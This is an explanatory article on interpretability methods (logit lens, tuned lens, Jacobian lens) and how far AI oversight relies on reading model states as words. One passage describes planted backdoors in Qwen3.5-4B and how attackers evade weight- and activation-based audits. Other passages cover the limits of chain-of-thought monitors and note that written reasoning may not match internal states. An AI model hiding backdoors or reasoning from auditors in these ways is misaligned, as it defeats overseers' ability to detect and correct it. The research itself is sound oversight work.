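# How much of AI oversight assumes that a model's internal states can be read as words

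## What it means for an internal state to be readable in words

A large language model is a program that takes a passage and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this prediction. Between input and output, the model works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training, rather than a person, determines what the numbers stand for. Oversight means checking what the model is doing and why, so that people can catch deception, sabotage or plain error in time. Overseers read words far more easily than vectors, so many of their tools turn the vectors into words or use words the model has already written. Relying on these tools means assuming that whatever an overseer needs to know about the computation has some counterpart in the model's vocabulary.

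### From tokens to scores

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list, the vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and from then on keeps one vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer changes the stream only by adding to it. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write one layer as two additions to the stream h:

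h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, h is the original embedding plus every update.

Then comes the scoring. A normalization step rescales h to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of numbers per token, turns the result into one score per token. These scores are the logits:

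logits = W_U norm(h)

To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the products. A token scores high when the state points in the direction of its row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compress models. One complete run from input to prediction is called a forward pass.

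### Why the middle layers might be readable, and why nothing guarantees it

When the vector h at the last layer is scored against the vocabulary, the top tokens are the model's prediction. Reading h the same way halfway up the stack relies on the unproven assumption that whatever matters in h shows up as tokens, and that the top tokens name what the model is computing with.

There are decent reasons to expect a model's intermediate states to be readable as words. All layers add to one shared stream that must end in token scores, so it would be convenient for content to sit near its token's direction early on. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a more formal argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Their theorem says that if a linear map such as W_U can recover a feature of the text in every context, the information about that feature must lie in the same fixed set of directions in every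 context. To test models without that constraint, they trained small transformers on modular division with a nonlinear network in place of the linear output map. One such model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on its internal states managed only about 20%, though in some other runs the states came out linear anyway. So a linear output map does push a model toward representing features in consistent directions. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map reads, and a good deal of the computation between layers is nonlinear.

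*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a looser argument. Anthropic requested this public review of its own *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which studies which internal vectors dispose a model to produce which words. The reviewer uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else, before the text mentions a sport. Many later computations might need "basketball", so it is efficient to represent it with one shared direction. Almost any direction would do, but the one that leads to outputting "basketball" is the same everywhere, so training may keep reinforcing it while other directions cancel out. The reviewer offers this as a guess, and finds it surprising that applying the unembedding to middle layers works even somewhat.

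The computer scientist John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the additive picture supports weaker conclusions than people draw from it. If you add a vector v to the stream at a middle layer, the final state does not become the old final state plus v, because every later layer receives a different input and, being nonlinear, adds something different. Scoring v against W_U therefore captures v's direct effect on the output but not its effects through later layers. Only the last layer has a guaranteed relation to the predictions, so whether earlier layers are readable is an empirical question.

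Training does not settle which directions represent which concepts either. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Real models are somewhat more constrained, because individual coordinates do carry special meaning, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a standard training algorithm. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that the directions in a model's middle layers are only loosely tied to those at its output. Two 12-layer models, trained identically except for the random seed, held their concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart even after Oskin had aligned their output readouts. Oskin also built fixed rotations into the middle of such models before training, using thirteen different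 rotations across twenty-five runs, and the models reached the same quality regardless. Oskin's models all have about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Oskin tested no larger ones.

It is also an open question which matrix should be used to translate internal states into tokens. The unembedding matrix, W_U, does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with no layers, the two matrices together must predict the next token from the present one, so they should send "Barack" to "Obama" and not back to "Barack". Some models use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. *VASAE* (2026) proposes naming internal directions after tokens. According to that paper, when the two matrices differ, embedding rows describe directions near the input, and unembedding rows may suit the later layers better.

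### How a state can escape the vocabulary

A vocabulary readout is any method that describes a vector by its highest-scoring tokens. Such a method can miss a state because the state lies in directions that the unembedding matrix W_U barely maps to token scores, because it is encoded in different coordinates, or because no single token names it. Each of these failures needs a different fix.

Two states can give the same readout even when they differ greatly, if the difference lies along a direction that has little weight in W_U. Consider a toy model with a three-number state, two tokens and no normalization. The token rows are cat = (1, 0, 0.01) and dog = (0, 1, 0.01). The state (1, 0, 5) scores 1.05 for cat and 0.05 for dog, while (1, 0, −5) scores 0.95 and −0.05. Both favor cat by exactly 1.00, so after the softmax the readout is about 73% cat and 27% dog for each. Yet 96% of each state's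 squared length (25/26) lies in the third coordinate, where the two are opposite, and a later layer with a weight on that coordinate would respond to them in opposite ways.

Real models have room for this. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for layers to pass information along. That room might hold alternative continuations and intermediate results that never directly drive the current token, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Researchers call the most weakly read directions the dark space, and usually identify them by the smallest singular values of W_U.

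A direction that W_U barely reads can still affect a prediction if the leading candidates differ along it. If dog's row were (0, 1, −0.01), the two margins would be 1.10 and 0.90, or about 75% and 71% for cat, so the third coordinate would have a small effect. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested for this effect in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by altering the final state along the 5% of directions that W_U amplifies least. The logits moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. So after "She poured the milk into the", a shift that is tiny across the whole vocabulary can still decide between "cup" and "glass".

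Strict invisibility is rare because a model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its stream has dimensions. The models that Oskin trained have 50,257 tokens and a stream 768 numbers wide. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens for two models with streams 2,880 wide. With about seventy token rows for every dimension, the rows can span the entire space, and then almost any change of state moves some logits at least slightly. Given every logit at full precision, one could usually solve for the normalized state. But an overseer looks only at the top ten or twenty tokens, and in practice misses whatever ranks below them. "Outside the vocabulary" therefore nearly always means that the effect on the logits is faint or scattered across many tokens.

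A readout is also ambiguous because there are more tokens than dimensions. Many different combinations of token directions add up to the same vector, so no list of words is the only way to describe a state. Saurez and colleagues note that tokens also have to share directions, because they can't each have their own. A high score for "Paris" may therefore come from a general association with France that "France" and "Bordeaux" share.

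A middle layer may store a word in different coordinates from the ones W_U reads. With the original toy rows, suppose a middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 0, 1) and later layers move the third number into first place. Scoring this state directly gives 0.01 for both cat and dog. Moving the third number into first place before scoring gives (1, 0, 0), which favors cat by 1.00. The logit lens applies W_U to middle layers as they stand, and its successors try to fix this failure, which is possible with the right map. But a map that moved the third number into second place would turn the same state into "dog", so the tool's output depends partly on how its designers chose or trained the map.

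Oskin's measurements suggest that small transformers keep their working content away from the output directions, and that this helps keep predictions at different positions separate. At each of the twelve layers, the vectors that attention added to the residual stream were 75 to 96 degrees away from the final logits when converted to token scores. Attention averages vectors across positions, so if those vectors carried predictions, averaging would mix each position's prediction with its neighbors'. To test this, Oskin rotated the averaged vectors 10 degrees toward the output directions, which damaged next-token prediction 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. With the averaging across positions removed, the ratio dropped to 1.05.

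Some content has no single token, so a vocabulary readout could not fully express it even with perfect coordinates. One example in *Verbalizable Representations* is "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions for a model in a document that it will read. The readout shows two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Quantities can also be hard to read. Many models give each digit its own token, yet the review argues that a model that computes twenty-two as an intermediate step probably has a direction for it. When Anthropic's researchers had a model silently count the characters in a 40-character line, the readout showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty. This is good evidence that the model was counting, but it doesn't identify the exact count. Relations are the hardest to read. A list containing "spider", "legs"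 and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what, and adding more single tokens would not settle it.

### What different oversight methods depend on

Methods that project states onto tokens depend most heavily on the vocabulary. All three failures apply to them, though a good change of coordinates can remove one.

Other methods put states into sentences. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's internal vector as input and describes it in prose. It can write "prompt injection" or "a spider has eight legs", so it isn't limited to one token per concept. Because it receives the whole vector, it could in principle also report the toy model's third coordinate. But it can only describe content that can be put into words, and it still has to find those words. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that such descriptions can be confabulations, fluent statements with no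 basis in the vector.

A chain-of-thought monitor is a model or a person that reads the text a model writes while it reasons, before the final answer, and looks for signs of misbehavior. The monitor does not use the model's internal vectors, so the geometry of W_U is irrelevant to it. It depends on the reasoning that matters passing through the written text. A model might write down its intermediate steps honestly even if no readout can decipher the directions that hold them. Perfectly legible states, meanwhile, do not guarantee that the written text matches them. Evidence against one kind of method therefore does not automatically count against the others.

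### Testing a readout by changing the state

A readout may produce sensible words about something the model does not use. The same is true of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on internal vectors to detect one chosen property. A probe on the toy model's third coordinate would separate the two states perfectly, even if no later layer responds to that coordinate.

The standard test is a causal intervention, in which researchers change the state, let the forward pass continue, and see whether behavior changes. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, their readout showed "Soccer". They removed the part of the state that lay along the Soccer direction, added an equal amount along the Rugby direction, and changed nothing else. The model answered "Rugby". The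 test works just as well on states that a vocabulary readout cannot detect. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) used it to show that swapping only the weakly read part of the stream can severely impair a model's ability to copy from its context.

Interventions also have weaknesses. An edit may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, and almost any large enough edit breaks something, which is why Kuleshova and colleagues compared their swaps with others that damaged ordinary prediction equally. The reviewer adds that an approximate direction does more harm in an intervention than in a readout, because the edit puts the error into the model along with the concept. Steering toward a word can also make the model say the word, and everything it writes afterward then follows from having said it.

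A successful experiment is also limited in what it shows. Swapping the first two numbers of the toy state (1, 0, 5) makes the model prefer dog by 1.00, as expected from the readout. This confirms that those two numbers drive the answer, but an overseer who ran the experiment would still know nothing about the 5.

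## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest vocabulary readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. It needs no training. You take the residual-stream vector h at some layer and token position, apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix, and rank the tokens by the result:

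logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

At a middle layer, the logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

### What it showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers wide, while the model read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers mostly gave nonsense, or words that were at least the right part of speech. Then the readings improved. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it was "million", though the model finally settled on a comma and the real text continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the token that the model would end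 up choosing was usually already near the top of the ranking.

The post offers two reasons why this works. Each layer adds to its input, so layers tend to keep the same coordinates by default. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over a few big ones.

In one example from the post, the lens misses something the model uses. The text contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks that word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere, because it copied it. nostalgebraist then looked at the first "plasma" and found that the word stayed unusually high in the rankings at that position through later layers. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is well above chance but far too low for the short lists that overseers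 read.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, points out that later layers can also overwrite a token that tops the list at layer 10. So rank alone is not enough to rule out a word's presence or to establish that the model will use it.

### Why it fails in early layers and in other models

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible continuation.

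Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's problems to two causes. First, later layers may add updates that are far from zero on average, so a state without them is unlike anything the final scoring step normally receives. Second, the coordinates that represent information drift from layer to layer. When they compared how the numbers in the stream vary together at different layers, the patterns were less similar the farther apart the layers were. A few dimensions also have enormous variance at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison.

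Even sensible-looking words can mislead, because the lens favors some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared it with the model's own average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, are 0.0068 bits apart. A word that appears repeatedly in the readings may therefore come from the lens rather than the text.

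The logit lens therefore repairs none of the three failures: weakly read directions, mismatched coordinates and concepts without a token of their own.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to fix the coordinates by learning them. For each layer they train a matrix A and a vector b, which together form an affine map, and apply the map before the usual scoring:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

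The vector b represents the average of the missing updates, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts only A and b, leaving the model frozen, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction and the reading. KL divergence measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on eight graphics cards.

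The tuned lens was a clear improvement on the logit lens by the standard of the time. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it had lower perplexity at every depth. Perplexity measures how uncertain a set of predictions is, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing at random among ten tokens. The tuned lens also gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and it was much less biased toward particular tokens. Its maps carried over to fine-tuned models. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

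Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They found the directions that mattered most to the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased each one from the model's state, and measured the change in the model's output. A direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The converse was weaker, since erasing even the directions that the lens hardly used always changed the model's output a little.

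The tuned lens partly repairs the three failures. In the toy model that stores "cat" in the third number, it can learn to move "cat" to the first. It can also turn a direction that W_U barely reads into one that W_U reads well, which the logit lens cannot do. But it is trained to make either change only if doing so improves the match with the model's next-token prediction, so it may lose information that a state holds for use twenty tokens later. The output is still a list of single tokens, so concepts without a token of their own are no easier to see.

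An affine map cannot reproduce nonlinear computation either. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes attention heads whose contribution points toward the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms it. These heads score low under both lenses.

### Skipping to the answer

The more serious objection is that training rewards the map only for matching the model's final prediction. Suppose a question has the answer "red", and the model gets there by first identifying the planet Mars. Say the final prediction is 90% "red" and 10% other tokens. A reading of 50% "Mars", 40% "red" and 10% others would be more informative about the middle of the computation, but it diverges from the final prediction by about 1.05 bits. A reading that repeats the final prediction has zero divergence. So wherever the map can work out the answer early, training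 pushes it to output the answer instead of the intermediate step.

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this in Claude models. On a prompt of this kind, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58%, then showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens's ranking sometimes included "Mars", but likely outputs ranked above it.

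They then assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the next word, and counted how often each lens ranked that concept near the top. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall. It recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token was a period or a line break, since predicting punctuation does little to reveal the concept. They also tested their own Jacobian lens, which reads a state by its average effect on later outputs. Of the three, the tuned lens agreed best with the final prediction at every depth, which is what it was trained to do.

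*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, extends the criticism to both older lenses, on the grounds that they are mainly designed to show what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. This matters for studies that look for hidden steps, such as *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which compares models' written reasoning with their internal states on two-hop questions, where the model must first find a linking entity. Along with a linear probe, it uses tuned lenses to rank the linking entity's first token at every layer. A high rank is decent evidence that the entity is present, but the model may have computed the entity even if it ranks low, because the low rank may result from the lens's training objective.

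Studies also disagree about what the tuned lens measures in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common words dominate the lens's early readings and, after a validity check, concludes that these readings reflect information in those layers. Anthropic's result suggests another explanation, at least for Claude. In the first third of the layers, removing the constant b made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage there came from b, which is the same for every text. A constant trained to match predictions on average will favor common words whatever the input. The two studies used different models, so each could be right about its own, but anyone reading an early layer with a tuned lens should first check how much of the reading remains without b.

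### English words inside Llama-2

The best-known finding from the logit lens comes from the 2024 paper *Do Llamas Work in English?*, in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama-2 models, trained on about 90% English text, use English as an intermediate step when they handle other languages. They had the models translate French, German or Russian words, such as "fleur", into Chinese, choosing words whose Chinese and English translations could both be identified as tokens. They also had the models repeat words and fill in blanks.

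In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word 花 nor the English word "flower" had any noticeable probability. "Flower" rose sharply around the middle, and 花 overtook it only near the end. The pattern held for translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts at all three model sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, and was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would have mapped an English-like state directly to the Chinese output, erasing the pattern they were looking for.

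Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the training text was mostly English. A second measurement kept them from concluding that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They computed how closely each state lines up with the token rows of W_U, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. In the 70B model this "token energy" stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English in the readout. Yet from layer 41 the readout had an entropy of only 1 to 2 bits, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among two to four tokens. So the lens gave a clear English word for a state that mostly pointed away from the output vocabulary.

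The readings are much better evidence of which concept a state represents than of which language it is in. A fixed preference for English tokens in the lens could not explain why the reading is "flower" rather than "street" or "seven", so the state must contain something specific to flowers. But that preference could easily cause a language-neutral flower concept to be read as "flower" instead of 花.

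In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed how much the lens itself can contribute to a reading. They fitted Jacobian lenses to two open models, once on English text and once on Chinese, and applied both to the same internal states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave 伦敦 (London). On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1% to 10%. Learned maps of the tuned-lens type also differed across languages.

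This result undercuts any argument that uses a fitted lens's English output as evidence that a model computes in English. He and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers made such an argument about a Chinese prompt. The result does not overturn what Wendler and colleagues measured, because they used the plain logit lens, which is not fitted to any text.

### Features instead of tokens

He and colleagues' own proposal is to explain a score by something other than the token's name. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on the rows of W_U. Each token's row then becomes an average row, plus a few feature directions with coefficients, plus a leftover. Multiplying a state by these pieces divides the token's score among them. For the difference between two tokens A and B, feature i contributes

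(coefficient of i in A − coefficient of i in B) × (state · direction of i)

The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" after the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the leftover for −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. The token "bug" alone would not show which meaning was active, because all senses of a word share one row of the unembedding matrix. On a benchmark of ambiguous words, eight features per sense were enough to identify the intended sense about 90% of the time in the same model.

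This also clarifies the disagreement between languages. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses chose different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75%. For example, "London" and 伦敦 share such a feature. When the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases for Qwen (pooled over layers) and about 60% for Ministral.

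The method therefore partly addresses the lack of a suitable token, one of the three failures, because a feature can be narrower than a word or span several languages. It still uses the coordinates of whichever lens it explains. It also cannot recover content that never affected the scores, because it only divides up scores that W_U has already produced. This division is approximate. In the six models on which He and colleagues compared methods, the features reproduced 72% to 81% of tested score differences with the right sign and less than 50% error.

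### Reading weights and neurons

The same projection works on a model's weights, with no input text. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has an output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how active it is. Multiplying that vector by W_U shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses.

The blog post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* lists twenty neurons from layer 13 of that model. One matches "coming" and its variants with a score of 0.31, another matches "det" and a third "St". Most of the others score around 0.08 on unrelated fragments such as "hazi", "unders" and "Lak". The neurons that match words well are mostly in the model's later layers. A neuron may have a specific function and still match no word, either because later layers transform its output or because no word names that function.

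In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a model whose units are pushed toward being clearly on or off, which made these explanations easier to separate than in most studies. Under the plain projection, the outputs of the middle-layer units looked like noise. A tuned lens recovered readable content several layers earlier, so mismatched coordinates explained part of the problem. But while 78% of the feed-forward inputs were clean detectors of particular contexts, only about half decoded to any category of words. The undecoded ones tended to be abstract and could not be named even with better coordinates.

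Auditors use weight projection to look for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the original weights from the modified ones, and decoded the directions that had changed most. If the hidden behavior is to talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top of the decoded words. A refined Jacobian lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all twelve settings, and it placed a target word in the top ten in eleven of them.

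An attacker can still hide the backdoor. Comparing weights failed when the attacker rearranged a layer's hidden units or trained only the layers that read from the residual stream. Comparing activations or outputs failed when the attacker penalized the model for favoring the backdoor's words on ordinary text. No method withstood both attacks. The scoring also relied on the target word, which a real auditor would not know in advance.

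### Detectors built on layer-by-layer logits

Some oversight researchers give lens readings to a classifier instead of a person. Belrose and colleagues tried this in 2023 to detect prompt injections. They recorded the tuned lens's probabilities for each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B and flagged inputs for which the sequence of probabilities across layers was unusual. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured distances between raw middle-layer states without converting them to tokens, did as well or better on eight of the nine.

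Most of the recent detectors target hallucinations, meaning fluent but false or unsupported statements. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (2026), Lee and Yoshinaga ask a model whether a statement is true and track the logit lens's scores for six words, such as "True", "Yes" and "Incorrect", through the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces each case to at most 192 numbers. A small classifier using these scores was right 90.7% of the time, against 90.5% for one using a full 4,096-number state. Neither added much, because the model's own answers were already right 90.0% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's own answers were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the method raised this to 74%. It avoids the problem of unnamed concepts only because the task supplies the relevant words. *Same Attention, Different Truths*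 (2026) also starts with known words and uses the logit lens to flag objects that a vision-language model mentions but may not have seen in the image.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to detect hallucinations without reading any words. At each layer, it applies the lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, and keeps only the entropy of each result, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering benchmarks, a classifier using these entropies ranked a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 81% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat a strong earlier detector in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by 12 percentage points on average, and lost to a classifier using raw hidden states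 in only one.

The benchmarks supplied some of the wrong answers, so the detector may partly respond to a model processing an answer it would not have given. Its success is also weak evidence that states can be read as words. Randomly shuffling the tokens' names would make every lens reading gibberish to a person but leave the entropies unchanged.

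## The Jacobian lens and the share of a model's state it can name

The logit lens and the tuned lens both treat a middle-layer state as an early prediction of the next token, so they can miss content that the model is holding for later, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan". In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such content in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens scores each word by how strongly the state disposes the model to say it, now or later, averaged over many unrelated texts. They also measured how much of the state the lens accounts for and what happens when that part changes.

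### From a derivative to a list of words

Take the residual-stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and change one of its numbers by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It therefore slightly alters the final-layer vector at position t and at each later position t′. Dividing the change in each final number by the original change gives a derivative, and the table of all these derivatives is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data, and take the average:

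J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, t and t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's usual output steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the toy model that stores "cat" as (0, 0, 1), suppose later layers swap the first and third numbers. The derivatives reflect that swap, so without any training, J_ℓ turns the state into (1, 0, 0), which W_U scores as "cat".

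The lens also gives each token its own direction in the middle layer, v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's row in W_U, adjusted for the final normalization. For the toy "cat" this is (0.01, 0, 1), which points almost entirely along the third number. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step along v raises the token's average score more than an equal step in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use the same vectors to read a state and to edit it.

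Averaging matters because the derivative for a single passage mixes a concept's general effect on what the model tends to say with the model's use of the concept in that passage. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" should make "8" more likely, so a lens computed from that passage alone could label the spider direction "8". Few other passages involve counting legs, so this effect shrinks in the average. The tendency to mention spiders when they are relevant remains because it recurs across passages.

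It also matters that the change is tiny. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in the review of the paper quoted earlier that a tiny change leaves the nonlinear parts of later layers unchanged, so the derivative mostly reflects what the state already contains (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, published by Anthropic in 2026). The tuned lens, by contrast, also learns what later layers usually compute from such a state.

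On all six sets of prompts with a known hidden step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than either older lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. Ten passages were enough for it to beat both. Nanda attributes most of the measured lead over the logit lens to including later positions, because versions restricted to the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

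### What counts as J-space

Like the rows of W_U, the J-lens vectors can together span the whole stream, so any state would "consist of words" if enough vectors could be combined. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow combinations of only a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. A layer's J-space is the set of all states that such combinations can produce.

In a simple example, each state is a pair of numbers and the three token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If each state may use only one vector, the J-space is three rays from the origin, and nearly all of the plane lies outside it. If each state may use two, the J-space fills the plane. How much counts as J-space therefore depends on the limit on the number of vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of limit somewhat arbitrary.

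Researchers split a real state by searching for the few vectors whose weighted sum comes closest to it. That sum is the state's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The remainder can still affect the output of the unembedding matrix, W_U. It may slightly raise the scores of thousands of tokens, in which case no short list of words describes it. Being outside the J-space is therefore different from lying in the dark space, which consists of the directions that barely affect W_U's output.

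The J-space contains more than what the model is about to say. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to groups of models, describes its target as information that a model does not output but could if asked.

### How little of the state it covers

Most of the measurements are on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To count the active vectors in a state, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the state with J-lens vectors, adding more until another one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers, and its median was around 25 from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Those vectors explained more of the variance in the states, measured in squared length, than the same number of random directions did, but the difference was never above 10%.

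Twenty-five vectors express fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any one comma, counting all the layers in that band, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in the category appeared after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. Together, the vectors were evidently expressing the single idea "animals". Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the paper, suggest in their commentary that the content at any moment may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate items.

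The first third may be nearly empty because early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or because they hold such content in a form that an average derivative across so many layers cannot capture. One experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and tracked the state without using the lens. In early layers the state shifted smoothly as the blend changed, but from about 38% of the depth it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The state therefore does behave differently where the lens starts to work, but earlier layers could still hold nameable content, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

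They also checked the features of a sparse autoencoder, which come from a learned dictionary rather than the vocabulary. After they set aside features that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15% of the features lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Most of the others were for bookkeeping, such as one that responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

### Swapping the part that words can name

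The J-space holds so little of the model's state that it might be a side effect the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building representations of concepts without the lens, splitting them, and swapping each part separately.

In the first test, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded its state just before it answered, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. The J-space part of this vector, built from 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance. They then returned to the task in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. Swapping one item for another counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

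The second test used 90 two-hop questions, each with an unstated linking concept. Each hidden concept's representation was the average of the states from different prompts that implied it, minus the average over all the concepts. Here a swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the answer that fit the new concept.

| | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
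| Success when swapping J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Same, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

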